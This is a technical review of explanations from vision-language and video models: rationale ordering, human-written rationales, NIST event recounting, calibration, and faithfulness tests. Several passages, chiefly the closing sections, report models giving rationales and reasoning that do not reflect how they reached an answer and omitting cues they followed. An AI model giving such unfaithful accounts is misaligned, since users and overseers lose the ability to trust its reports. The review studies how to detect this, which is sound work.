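In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) objected that using separate networks to answer and to explain disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. The NLX-GPT model uses a single small language model, a compressed version of GPT-2, which receives the image's features and writes the answer and explanation as one string, such as "the answer is shuttle because ...". They argue that this ties the explanation to the process that produced the answer.

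The argument is only partly right, because a language model writes from left to right and each word can depend only on the words before it. If x stands for the image and question, a for the answer and r for the rationale, the probability of the whole string is:

Answer first: p(a, r | x) = p(a | x) × p(r | a, x)

Reasoning first: p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | r, x)

NLX-GPT writes its answer before its explanation, so the explanation cannot change that answer. Training on explanations may still change how the model answers in general, since the same weights produce both.

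Generating the answer and explanation as a single string doesn't guarantee that they fit together either. When asked whether it was raining in one picture, NLX-GPT generated "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey", and when asked whether it was daytime in another, it generated "yes because the man is standing in front of a kitchen stove". Sammani and colleagues suspected this happened because training gave the one or two words of the answer no more weight than any other words, but giving the answer more weight didn't help.

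### Reasoning first

In the remaining order, the model writes its reasons and then an answer that can depend on them. Chain of thought is the best-known version, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Liang and colleagues used a shorter version, with a brief rationale, so that they could compare it with the answer-first order under otherwise identical instructions. They tested two open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. On the airport question, the results were:

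| Model | Order | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Answer first | Air traffic (right) | The vehicles are air traffic controllers |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Reasoning first | Shuttle (wrong) | They probably carry passengers or luggage |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Answer first | Shuttle (wrong) | They are small shuttles or service vehicles |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Reasoning first | Shuttle (wrong) | They are utility vehicles for ground crews |

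When LLaVA wrote its reasons first, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one that followed from those reasons. Qwen's reasoning ended by ruling out "shuttles for passengers", but it still answered "shuttle". Reasons written first can shape the answer, but they don't have to, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether they did.

Across many questions, whether it was better to reason first or answer first depended on the model. In one task, models had to decide whether a sentence contradicted a picture. They were scored with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed contradictions and false ones. Qwen scored 79.2 when it reasoned first and 52.1 when it answered first, while LLaVA scored 62.4 when it reasoned first and 75.6 when it answered first. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes one way that reasoning first can lead to errors. In three examples, a VLM judged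 a statement correctly when it answered first but incorrectly when it reasoned first, although it perceived the relevant parts of the picture correctly both times. In one example, its reasoning shifted from what was in the picture to whether the food was typical.

Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, but answers can agree for other reasons. In one task, the model had to match a caption to one of two pictures, and LLaVA nearly always chose the first. When the second was correct, its answers agreed across the two orders 98.7 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent of them were right. Training on rationales made LLaVA's answers more consistent on most tasks. It then answered "air traffic" in both orders, but its answer-first rationale now described the vehicles as carrying passengers.

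### Learning from rationales that people wrote

PJ-X and NLX-GPT learned to write rationales from VQA-X, a dataset that Park's group collected. It contains 41,817 short rationales for 32,886 questions about photographs. The researchers chose questions that earlier annotators thought a child would need to be at least nine to answer, because answers to easier questions, such as what color a banana is, are hard to explain. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a shorter account of the project, annotators saw the image, the question and the answer, and were asked to write a clause that could follow the word "because".

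The annotators were therefore justifying an answer that someone had given them, and they knew nothing about any model. During training, the software makes the next word of the human rationale more probable by minimising this penalty:

L = −Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_t−1, x)

where w_t is the word in position t. Suppose the question is whether it is raining, and the next word in the human rationale is "umbrellas". A model that gives this word a probability of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.22, while one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.3. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrived at its answer. A model that answers "yes" only because "yes" is the usual answer to such questions still gets the lower penalty for mentioning umbrellas. This probably explains why NLX-GPT could mention green trees in a picture it had received in greyscale, as Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion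 of Competence*, found.

Researchers also score generated rationales by how closely they resemble human ones. Automatic measures count shared words and phrases. Park and colleagues also asked people to compare the two, and the judges rated 45.1 per cent of PJ-X's rationales on VQA-X as at least equal to the human ones. Sammani and colleagues asked judges whether each rationale justified the answer, on a scale from "no" to "yes". NLX-GPT scored 83 out of 100, and the best earlier model scored 72. Both groups of judges saw only rationales for correct answers, so the scores do not cover rationales for wrong answers, which matter most for over-reliance.

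The evidence on rationales for wrong answers is mixed. Park and colleagues show examples in which PJ-X's rationale fitted its mistake. When it wrongly labelled an activity "vacuuming", for instance, both its attention map and its sentence picked out an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner. But Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, found that their generator tended to support the correct answer even when told to justify another. They attribute this to training data that contain rationales only for correct answers. A mismatch between answer and rationale can alert the user to an error, whereas a rationale that fits a wrong answer gives no warning.

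Human rationales also vary in quality. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVR-X*, quote one from another dataset that repeats itself: "If a woman holds a child she is holding a child." Software wrote the 3.6 million rationales in their own dataset, CLEVR-X, which uses computer-generated pictures of blocks, balls and cylinders. Each picture has a complete record of its objects and their positions. Each question corresponds to a small program, such as "find the purple metallic ball, find the cyan objects to its right, count them". The software runs the program on the record, notes which objects it used, and fills in a template. In this example, the resulting rationale places one cyan cylinder to the right of the ball.

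These rationales are correct by construction and mention everything needed to reach the answer. But they describe how the program answered the question, and a model trained on them may answer it some other way. A model can also become good at writing explanations without becoming good at the task. PJ-X's rationales were closer to the reference sentences than those of a rival design by Wu and Mooney (58.9 against 52.5 on one similarity measure, for correctly answered questions), but PJ-X answered only 63.0 per cent of the questions correctly, against the rival's 80.3 per cent.

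### Assembling text from the regions a model attended to

Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, avoided training on rationales altogether. Their method, developed at SRI International, takes phrases that annotators had already written about parts of a picture and uses the VQA model's attention map to choose among them. It scores each phrase as follows:

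score = attention in the region × language-model score × √(length of phrase) ÷ log(area of region)

The language-model score measures how likely the phrase is to follow the question and answer in ordinary text. The other two terms favour detailed phrases and small regions. All else being equal, a nine-word phrase scores 1.5 times as high as a four-word phrase, and a region of 100 pixels scores twice as high as one of 10,000. The software puts "The picture shows:" in front of the best phrases.

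For the question "Why is the woman holding a racket?" and the answer "To hit the ball", the top five phrases included "a woman hitting a tennis ball". When the researchers removed the attention term, the top three were "a tennis ball", "a yellow tennis ball" and "a small tennis ball". Four members of the research group rated nearly 2,000 explanations for about 220 questions without knowing which method had produced them. Explanations produced with the attention term scored higher on 52 per cent of questions and lower on 28 per cent. The test was small, the raters were colleagues, and they rated relevance rather than whether the explanations helped anyone judge an answer.

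The text has a real but loose link to the model. Attention affects both the answer and the choice of phrases, but the words come from human annotators, as in Alipour and colleagues' later displays, and may be right even where the model was wrong. The language-model term also depends on the answer. If the model had answered "badminton" to a question about the game, the method would have favoured the phrases that go best with badminton, and "a woman holding a racket" would have been a good enough match.

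### Comparing rationales for rival answers

Wu and colleagues put rationales to a different use. Instead of explaining the chosen answer, their system compares the reasons for several possible answers before choosing. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary VQA model gives a confidence to each of its ten best answers.
2. For each answer, the software retrieves eight human rationales from the training data. They come from questions with that same answer whose images and wording most resemble the new case. In another version, the system generates the rationales.
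3. A second network, the verifier, scores how well each rationale supports the answer, given the image and the question.
4. The software multiplies each answer's confidence by the score of its best rationale and picks the answer with the highest product.

One example is a photograph of a train with the question "Is this in an Asian country?" The VQA model gave "no" a confidence of 0.88 and "yes" 0.79. It scores each answer separately, so the figures need not add up to 1. One rationale for "no" was that the wording on the train was in English, and the best rationale for "no" scored 0.17. One rationale for "yes" was that the signs were all in Japanese, and the best rationale for "yes" scored 0.97. Multiplying each answer's confidence by its best rationale score gives 0.15 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", so the system changed its answer to "yes", which was correct.

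The method raised the VQA-X accuracy of Up-Down, a VQA model from 2018, by 4.5 points (from 74.2 to 78.7 per cent) and that of LXMERT, a transformer from 2019, by 1.2 points (from 76.8 to 78.0 per cent). With more initial training on ordinary questions, the gains were 1.8 and 1.0 points. Most of the 4.5-point gain came from training with the verifier. Up-Down still reached 77.8 per cent when the researchers left out the final multiplication, so that it did not compare rationales when answering. Learning to match rationales to pictures apparently gave the model better features.

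The system also wrote better rationales than the team's earlier system, although crowd judges still clearly preferred human ones. In Wu and colleagues' original paper, a rationale earned two points for beating its rival and one for a tie. The new system earned 55.6 per cent as many points as the human writers, compared with 49.5 per cent for the earlier system. Ferguson and colleagues' retrospective on the project describes these figures differently, as the percentage of the time that judges rated the machine's rationales as good as or better than human ones.

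In this design the rationales measurably affect the answer, but the retrieved ones describe other pictures. An analyst who reads "the signs are all in Japanese" might look for the signs and find none. Wu and colleagues also warned that such a system could give a wrong answer with a reasonable explanation and persuade users to accept it.

### What users see of a current model's reasoning

Current VLMs can produce all three orders, depending on the instructions. Many also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being asked. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that reason about a picture mainly in text, such as OpenAI's o1 of 2024, from those that also use the image in intermediate steps, such as o3 and o4-mini of 2025.

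Users often can't read this reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen3-VL can read all the text it writes, but OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its models and returns a summary at most. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested one of these models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per case, while its visible assessments averaged 1,000 to 1,300. The reasoning summary was empty in 50, 20 and 7 per cent of cases under the three sets. These cases involved text only, but an analyst who sent images to the same kind of model would face the same limits.

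Such an analyst may therefore have a summary of the reasoning, a rationale in the final answer, or both, but can't check either against the original reasoning. Asking for reasons before the answer doesn't solve this, because the model may already have selected "shuttle" in the hidden text. The visible rationale would then come after the decision, even though it appears first on the screen.

### Confidence stated in words

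A VLM can also state how confident it is, for instance "90 per cent". This would help an analyst a great deal if the figure were reliable. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, and researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

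ECE = Σ_m (n_m ÷ n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 answers at 70 per cent confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

Xuan and colleagues found that most vision-language models of 2024 and 2025 were overconfident. On the image questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-4.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.321 and o1 had 0.245, while o3 had 0.047. On three sets of video questions, GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.225 to 0.549 and o3 from 0.051 to 0.092. They attribute the improvement to reasoning with images. That may be right, but the only two models that reason this way came from the same company, and one of them, o4-mini, had an ECE of 0.327 on a set of mathematical diagrams.

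A low ECE isn't enough for appropriate reliance. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to reject. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, therefore tested whether stated confidence depends on the preceding reasoning. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

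The researchers first replaced parts of each model's written reasoning and measured how much its confidence changed. Swapping in a different answer made almost no difference in 58 to 72 per cent of comparisons for the original model, and in 78 to 89 per cent for the calibrated one. They then blocked the models' access to increasing amounts of their own reasoning. Confidence fell slightly as more of the text was blocked, but rose again when all of it was blocked.

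They also looked for phrases that express doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5 per cent of the original model's reasoning texts and 57.2 per cent of the calibrated model's, but confidence did not consistently fall after them. In one case the original model produced six such phrases, then gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Someone who saw only the answer and the score, without the reasoning, would have missed these signs of doubt and had good reason to accept the answer.

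## Explaining video classifications and displaying the evidence

An analyst who receives a ten-minute recording labelled "changing a vehicle tyre" still has to find the part that justifies the label. An explanation that links each reason to a moment in the recording can shorten that search. From 2012 to 2014, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such explanations in a task called multimedia event recounting, part of TRECVID, its regular evaluation of video search systems.

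### Listing the evidence for an event

The events were activities in which people interact with each other or with objects, such as town hall meetings, rock climbing and grooming an animal. For each event, NIST gave developers a kit with a definition, a description of typical evidence and example videos. *Multimedia Event Detection and Multimedia Event Recounting Tasks* (Fiscus, Sanders and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the kit for rock climbing, which lists evidence such as ropes and harnesses, hands and feet moving along a rock face, and the clink of carabiners. In 2013 the full search collection held 98,000 clips, or 3,722 hours of video. Systems flagged clips that seemed to contain an event and produced a recounting, or list of evidence, for each one.

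The first round used only text. Under NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2012), judges read each recounting without seeing the clip and tried to work out which of five events it described. They then received six clips of the same event and matched each recounting to its clip. *TRECVID 2012 GENIE* (2012) describes the Kitware team's results as promising on the first task but needing improvement on the second. The difference is unsurprising, because a list such as "rope, helmet, rock" identifies rock climbing but doesn't distinguish one climb from another. Every clip in this round contained its event, so the results could not show whether a recounting helps anyone reject a false alarm.

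NIST's *TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2013) asked for links to the footage as well. Each piece of evidence had the following fields, shown here with hypothetical values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | A person turns a wrench on a wheel |
| Confidence that the evidence is there (0 to 1) | 0.8 |
| Importance for detecting the event (0 to 1) | 0.9 |
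| Source | Video (the alternatives were visible text, speech and other sounds) |
| Place in the order of presentation | 1 |
| Start and end time | 0:41 to 0:49 |
| Location | One box at the start time and one at the end time |

Confidence is separate from importance. For example, a system may be almost certain that it has found a tree, even though the tree has little to do with changing a tyre. Under the plan, the evidence would ideally be what the system had used to detect the event, but the judges had no way to check this.

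Ten judges assessed the recountings. They read every description, watched or listened to every linked excerpt, and graded how well the two matched. They then answered that the clip contained the event, that it didn't, or that they couldn't tell from the recounting. NIST calculated the share of correct decisions, the time the judges took as a percentage of the clips' running time, and the average grade for the descriptions. Some judges told NIST that the work was tedious and the questions unclear.

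*ISOMER* (Sun, Burns and colleagues, 2014) compares the ten submissions. With the best one, judges made the right decision 73.3 per cent of the time but took 149 per cent of the clips' running time, longer than watching the clips in full. With Sun and colleagues' own system, judges were right 64.1 per cent of the time and took 41.8 per cent of the running time, or just under a minute for a clip of average length (about two and a quarter minutes).

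Those accuracy figures are weaker than they look. According to Fiscus and colleagues, NIST aimed to select four true detections and two false alarms for each event. A judge who accepted every clip in such a set would be right 67 per cent of the time, and only one submission did better. NIST counted "the recounting does not allow me to tell" as a wrong answer, so some of those errors may reflect justified doubt. The single score also doesn't show whether judges accepted false alarms (over-reliance) or rejected real events (under-reliance).

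Good descriptions didn't clearly lead to good decisions either. NIST's overview, *TRECVID 2013* (2013), compares the three scores with each other and warns that any apparent patterns may not be real. One team used the same description, "visual content matches examples", for every piece of evidence.

### How one system chose its evidence

Sun and colleagues started with 1,543 detectors, each trained to recognise one kind of object, scene, person or action. They divided each video into overlapping segments of 100 frames and recorded every detector's score for each segment. For each event, they trained a linear classifier, which gives every concept a weight. The software multiplies a segment's scores by these weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

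P_E(c) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w_E · X_c))

Here X_c is the list of detector scores for segment c, and w_E is the list of weights for event E. Suppose the weights for "birthday party" are 2 for blowing out candles, 1 for clapping and −1 for outdoors. A segment with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 has a weighted sum of 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.87. A segment with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 has a weighted sum of 0.4, which gives 0.60. The software would rank the first segment higher and describe it as "blowing candles", the concept that contributed 1.8 of the 1.9.

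Many of the raw descriptions would have puzzled a user. The software often chose "high jump" to describe videos of people winning a race, probably because both involve running outdoors. The team therefore gave many of the action concepts broader names, and "long jump" became "horizontal body movement". They also drew up a list of acceptable concepts for each event by hand, and the software left all others, including "eukaryotic organism", out of the recountings. This made the recountings more plausible but possibly less faithful, because users could not know whether an omitted concept had helped a segment rank first.

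The recounting was also only loosely linked to the decision it explained. The system flagged clips by averaging the results of several classifiers, some of which used visual and motion patterns that have no names. A separate classifier then picked the evidence, taking the event label as given. If the system had mistaken a barbecue for a birthday party, this classifier would still have looked for the segments most like a birthday party.

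Even so, the excerpts were useful, often more so than their descriptions. The descriptions often named things that weren't in the picture, but when an annotator examined 250 pieces of evidence, 75 per cent of the three-second excerpts contained enough to show whether the video's label was right. The evidence was mostly visual. *SESAME MER* (Bolles, 2013) reports that the team's recountings included visual concepts for 94 per cent of videos, speech for 15 per cent and on-screen text for 4 per cent. Bolles thought the filters for speech and text had been too strict.

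### Showing how the evidence adds up

NIST's *2014 TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection & Recounting Evaluation Plan* (2014) also required recountings to show how the system had combined the evidence into a score. Teams had to express each event as a query that an English-speaking judge could follow. One illustration was a query for a "board trick":

board trick = max(board, min(action, scene))

The board score is the highest of the scores for surfboard, skateboard and snowboard. The action score is the higher of those for jumping and flipping, and the scene score is the highest of those for ocean, city and snow. Suppose a clip scores 0.4 for skateboard, 0.9 for jumping and 0.7 for city, and lower on everything else. The smaller of the action and scene scores is 0.7, which is more than the board score of 0.4, so the clip's final score is 0.7. A user who can see the formula will notice that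 the score comes from somebody jumping in a city, which may well be parkour, and that the evidence for a board is weak. A user who saw only the list "skateboard, jumping, city" would probably accept the classification.

Judges in 2014 rated the evidence on five-point scales. Sanders, Joy and Fiscus (2014), in *Multimedia Event Recounting (MER)*, report that for every team the judges found the evidence more convincing when the clip really contained the event. This suggests that the recountings helped to separate real events from false alarms, but the judges watched excerpts of the clips, so the difference may have come from what they saw themselves rather than from the systems' descriptions or scores.

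### A system that answers queries about cooking videos

The team led from the University of Texas at Dallas in DARPA's programme built a system that answers queries about a single video. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's two layers. The lower layer is a 22-layer neural network of the GoogLeNet type. It labels each frame separately, using 28 labels for actions, objects and locations, such as "cut", "orange" and "plate". The upper layer is a probabilistic model, called a dynamic conditional cutset network, of how the true labels tend to change from frame to frame and how they relate to the neural network's output.

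A simplified, hypothetical calculation shows why time helps. Suppose the previous frame certainly showed an orange, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the object is still an orange and a 1 per cent chance that it is now a lemon. The network labels the new frame "lemon", which it does for 10 per cent of oranges and 80 per cent of lemons. The probability that the object is still an orange is:

(0.99 × 0.10) ÷ (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.93

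The upper layer would therefore treat the "lemon" label as a probable error. If the network kept returning "lemon" in later frames, the evidence would soon begin to favor that label.

The upper layer improved the labels only slightly, raising their overlap with the correct labels from 0.861 to 0.869 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained and tested the system on different frames from the same 17 videos, so it would probably do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. The upper layer's main advantage is that it can answer questions about combinations of labels over time, which the network, working frame by frame, cannot do.

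For the query "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?", the software looks for the combination of cut, orange and plate. It finds the segments most likely to contain this activity and ranks the most likely combinations in each. The screen shows the answer and a video player. Coloured bars under the player's progress bar mark the position and length of each relevant segment. Clicking on a bar moves the video to the start of that segment and turns the bar from blue to orange. The software selects the first segment by default.

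Two further panels describe the selected segment. One uses bars to show a score from 0 to 1 for each component of the most likely combination. The other ranks the three most likely combinations. Suppose the scores are 0.95 for "cut", 0.90 for "orange" and 0.45 for "plate", and the second combination on the list is "cut, orange, counter". The user can see that only the location is uncertain, and can click on the segment to check whether there is a plate.

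This display has two weaknesses for an analyst. It explains the upper layer's reasoning about labels but not why the network labelled something an orange, which a saliency map on the selected frame could help explain. The segments also support a "yes" much better than a "no", because one clear segment can prove that somebody cut an orange, but the user would have to watch the whole video to confirm that nobody did. Nourani and colleagues fixed the queries in advance in their experiments with non-specialists, although the full system accepts any query about actions, objects and locations.

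### Explanations that users can edit

The displays above let the user look at the evidence but not correct it. Raytheon BBN's team in DARPA's programme, which developed EQUAS (Explainable QUestion Answering System), came to see this as a limitation. Ferguson and colleagues say they began with static explanations such as heat maps, sentences and lists of features, which had mostly positive but limited effects. These explanations helped people estimate how competent the system was, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would succeed on a particular example.

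The team therefore proposed letting users edit an explanation and having the system act on the edits. If a system labelled a clip "loading activity" because two trucks were back to back, an analyst could remove the trucks from the explanation and mark a person carrying a crate instead. The system would then look for people carrying crates in later clips. NIST planned a related trial in 2014, in which judges would edit a team's query for an event to define a narrower event.

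A simpler interaction is to show several options and let the user choose. The EQUAS team tried this with software that follows written directions through photographed buildings. People saw the software's five best routes and picked the one that seemed to fit the directions best. Their choices scored 69.0 per cent on a measure of how closely a route followed the directions, compared with 60.2 per cent for the software alone. Perfect choices would have scored 84.6 per cent.

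Their aircraft-recognition prototype was designed for a user who has one picture of a new type of aircraft and wants to find more examples. In the first version, the software trained a simple classifier on that picture and showed the user five of its features. The user chose one, and the software changed that feature's weight so that it counted more heavily against a match than any other. Online workers made a helpful choice 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random picks. But their wrong choices lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms, so much that the average change was only 0.006.

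In the second version, the user painted distinctive parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip. The software returned the most similar images from a database and outlined the matching region in each. The user then marked regions as good or bad examples, and the software built a new classifier from those examples. People who knew something about the underlying system seemed to do better than online workers. Some users found they could improve the classifier by marking only bad examples, which the designers had not expected. Ferguson and colleagues described the work before it was finished and gave no accuracy figures.

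They conclude that interaction makes explanations much more useful. The route experiment gives some support for this, but the aircraft results do not yet. The researchers could tell whether an edit had helped because they had held back labelled images for testing. An analyst with one picture of a new aircraft would have no such images, and might make the classifier worse without noticing. Even a good edit makes the analyst's experience with the old version a less reliable guide to when to trust the new one.

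### Other choices in an analyst's display

A tool can show the evidence before or after the answer. NIST's judges reviewed all the evidence before deciding, but they already knew which event the system claimed to have found. The cooking system displays its answer alongside the evidence. A tool could instead hide the answer until the analyst has watched the segments and formed a view. The analyst would then be less likely to look only for confirmation, although the system's choice of segments could still be one-sided. Showing the answer first is quicker, which matters when an analyst has hundreds of items to sort.

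Designers must also decide whether to show explanations always or only on request. Always showing them can take a lot of time, as with the recountings that took longer to review than the clips. If each of 100 clips comes with a minute of evidence, an analyst who opens it for only 20 clips saves 80 minutes. But analysts may open the evidence only when an answer looks doubtful, and so miss wrong answers that look right. One compromise is to show a little evidence for every item and the rest on request, as the cooking system does with its segment bars and detailed panels.

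Confidence can appear as a number or in words. A number such as 0.83 is easy to compare with others, but its meaning is often unclear. Sun and colleagues used the same figure for the confidence and the importance of a visual segment, although NIST had defined them differently. In 2014, Sanders and colleagues compared three systems' confidence scores with judges' ratings of whether each description matched its excerpt, and found no consistent correlation. Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but one analyst may take "likely" to mean 60 per cent and another 90. An organisation can fix a range for each word, but the words will be no more reliable than the scores they are based on. The display should also make clear whether a score applies to the whole answer or to one piece of evidence. A system may give a high score for the presence of a truck and a much lower one for someone loading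 it.

Links back to the source are the simplest of these choices, but the excerpts they open can be too short. NIST wanted excerpts to be as short as possible, and a very short one can mislead. Three seconds of a man lifting a crate beside a truck may not show whether he is loading or unloading the truck. The player should let the analyst move backwards and forwards from the excerpt, as the cooking system does. The link should also lead to the matching time in the original recording, because an analyst may need that time to compare the scene with another camera's footage. If a clip begins at 14:10:00 in a day's footage, for example, evidence 41 seconds into the clip should link to 14:10:41.

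### Time-stamped evidence from current models

Current VLMs that accept video can write time-stamped evidence when a user asks for reasons. For example, a model can write that a man loosens the wheel nuts at 00:41, and the user's software can turn the time into a link. Gemini can also return bounding boxes for video frames, so a developer could ask it for all the fields in NIST's 2013 format without training a separate detector for each concept.

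However, a VLM writes these time stamps in the same way as it writes any other text, whereas Sun and colleagues' software took its times from segments it had already scored. The VLM may therefore give a moment when nothing relevant happens, or even one after the recording has ended. Software can catch times past the end by checking the recording's length, but somebody has to look at the footage to catch the irrelevant moments.

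The times also depend on which frames the model received. Many systems pass the model a sample of frames instead of the full video. If they send one frame per second, a handover that lasts half a second can fall between two frames and never reach the model. A tool that lists the sampled frames would let an analyst check whether the model failed to identify the handover or never received it. Starting playback a few seconds before the stated time would also allow for small errors in that time.

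A correct time stamp doesn't show that the model used that moment to reach its answer. When Yan and colleagues randomised coordinates in a test on still images, several models' accuracy barely changed outside counting. A similar experiment could replace the times in a video model's reasoning and measure whether its answers change. Until someone has tested a particular model this way, analysts should treat its time stamps as places to check the answer.

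## Tests of whether an explanation reflects the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system labels a clip "loading activity" and writes that a man is carrying a crate to a truck. The clip does show this, so the analyst finds the explanation convincing. But the system may have responded to the loading dock in the background, which appeared in nearly all of its training clips of loading. If so, it would give the same label to a clip of two drivers talking beside the dock.

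The first clip does the analyst no harm, because its label is right. The harm comes when the analyst, having read several sensible explanations, concludes that the system recognises people moving cargo and accepts its label for a clip that is too dark to check. Comparing the explanations with the footage would not have exposed the problem, because an explanation can match the picture, which is what Visual Fidelity scores measure, without reflecting how the model chose its label. Researchers therefore change the image, the model or the explanation and record what else changes.

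### Deleting and inserting the highlighted pixels

*RISE* (2018) proposed a method of the same name, which makes saliency maps by hiding thousands of random parts of an image, and two tests for such maps. In the deletion test, software removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the answer's probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability should rise sharply. The score in both tests is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, as in Xing and colleagues' comparison.

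A hypothetical example uses the car park again, divided into four equal parts. The model gives "yes, there is a white van" a probability of 0.85. One map ranks the parts in the order van, gate, tarmac, sky, and another reverses it.

| Parts deleted | Van ranked first | Sky ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 |
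| Area under the curve | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The map that ranks the van first does clearly better. In the insertion test the areas would be reversed, with 0.72 for that map and 0.32 for the other.

Both tests assume that the model treats a damaged picture as an ordinary picture with something missing. But a black rectangle over the van is also a dark, box-shaped object, and blur can look like fog. The probability may fall because the picture has become strange rather than because the van mattered. Two researchers who fill the gaps differently can also get different scores for the same map. An alternative called ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model on the damaged pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the result describes that new model, not the one the analyst uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) accepts either approach for checking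 RISE maps of tissue slides.

Duplicate evidence causes another problem. If the car park holds two white vans, deleting either one leaves the answer at "yes", so a map that correctly highlights the van the model relied on more will score badly at the first step.

### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that destroys what a model has learned and checks whether its saliency maps change. They illustrate the reasoning with a model that has only two inputs:

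f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient-based explanation of this model is the pair of weights. If the weights are 3 and 1, the explanation is that the output is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. Replacing the weights with random values of 0.5 and 2 reverses the explanation, as it should.

For an image model, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time while the others stay trained, or in successive layers until none remains trained. They redraw the explanation map and compare it with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. In another version of the test, they train a second model on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compare the two models' maps.

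*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Guided Grad-CAM is the combined map that showed the stripes and pointed ears of Selvaraju and colleagues' tiger cat. An edge detector that has learned nothing about cats would also trace these convincing details.

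Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights. A map could change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion than the test supports. It applied the test to an image classifier called HiT, found that the maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

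A failed test can also mislead, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures and the task. The researchers made pictures that each contained more than one object, then trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the object each model had to name and looked different from a random model's maps. When a picture contains only one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the model's weights are.

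### Comparing the map with where people look

Researchers can also compare a model's map with a human attention map. To make one, they record people's eye movements, or blur a picture and let people sharpen the parts they need to answer the question. Suppose the model ranks the four parts of the car park van, gate, tarmac, sky, and people rank them van, gate, sky, tarmac. Two parts differ by one rank each, so the rank correlation is:

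1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

Comparing explanation maps with human attention measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that a model which answers correctly uses the same regions as a person. If a classifier relies on the dock to recognise loading, a faithful map will highlight the dock and score badly, while a map that highlights the man with the crate will score well and hide the fault. *RISE* makes the same objection to all evaluation by human judges, who can't tell whether an explanation shows the true cause of a decision. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlighted the centre would agree fairly well with human attention, even if it wasn't based on any model.

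Comparing a map with the regions that experts have marked is more useful once other tests have given some reason to think the map is faithful. The pathology guidance recommends checking this overlap along with running insertion and deletion tests. If a map does well on the insertion and deletion tests but overlaps little with the experts' regions, the model is probably relying on something a specialist would not use.

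### Planting a misleading cue

Researchers test written reasoning by adding a cue that suggests a particular answer, seeing whether the model follows it, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended it to vision-language models and found that these models mentioned subtle biases in images less often than explicit ones in text.

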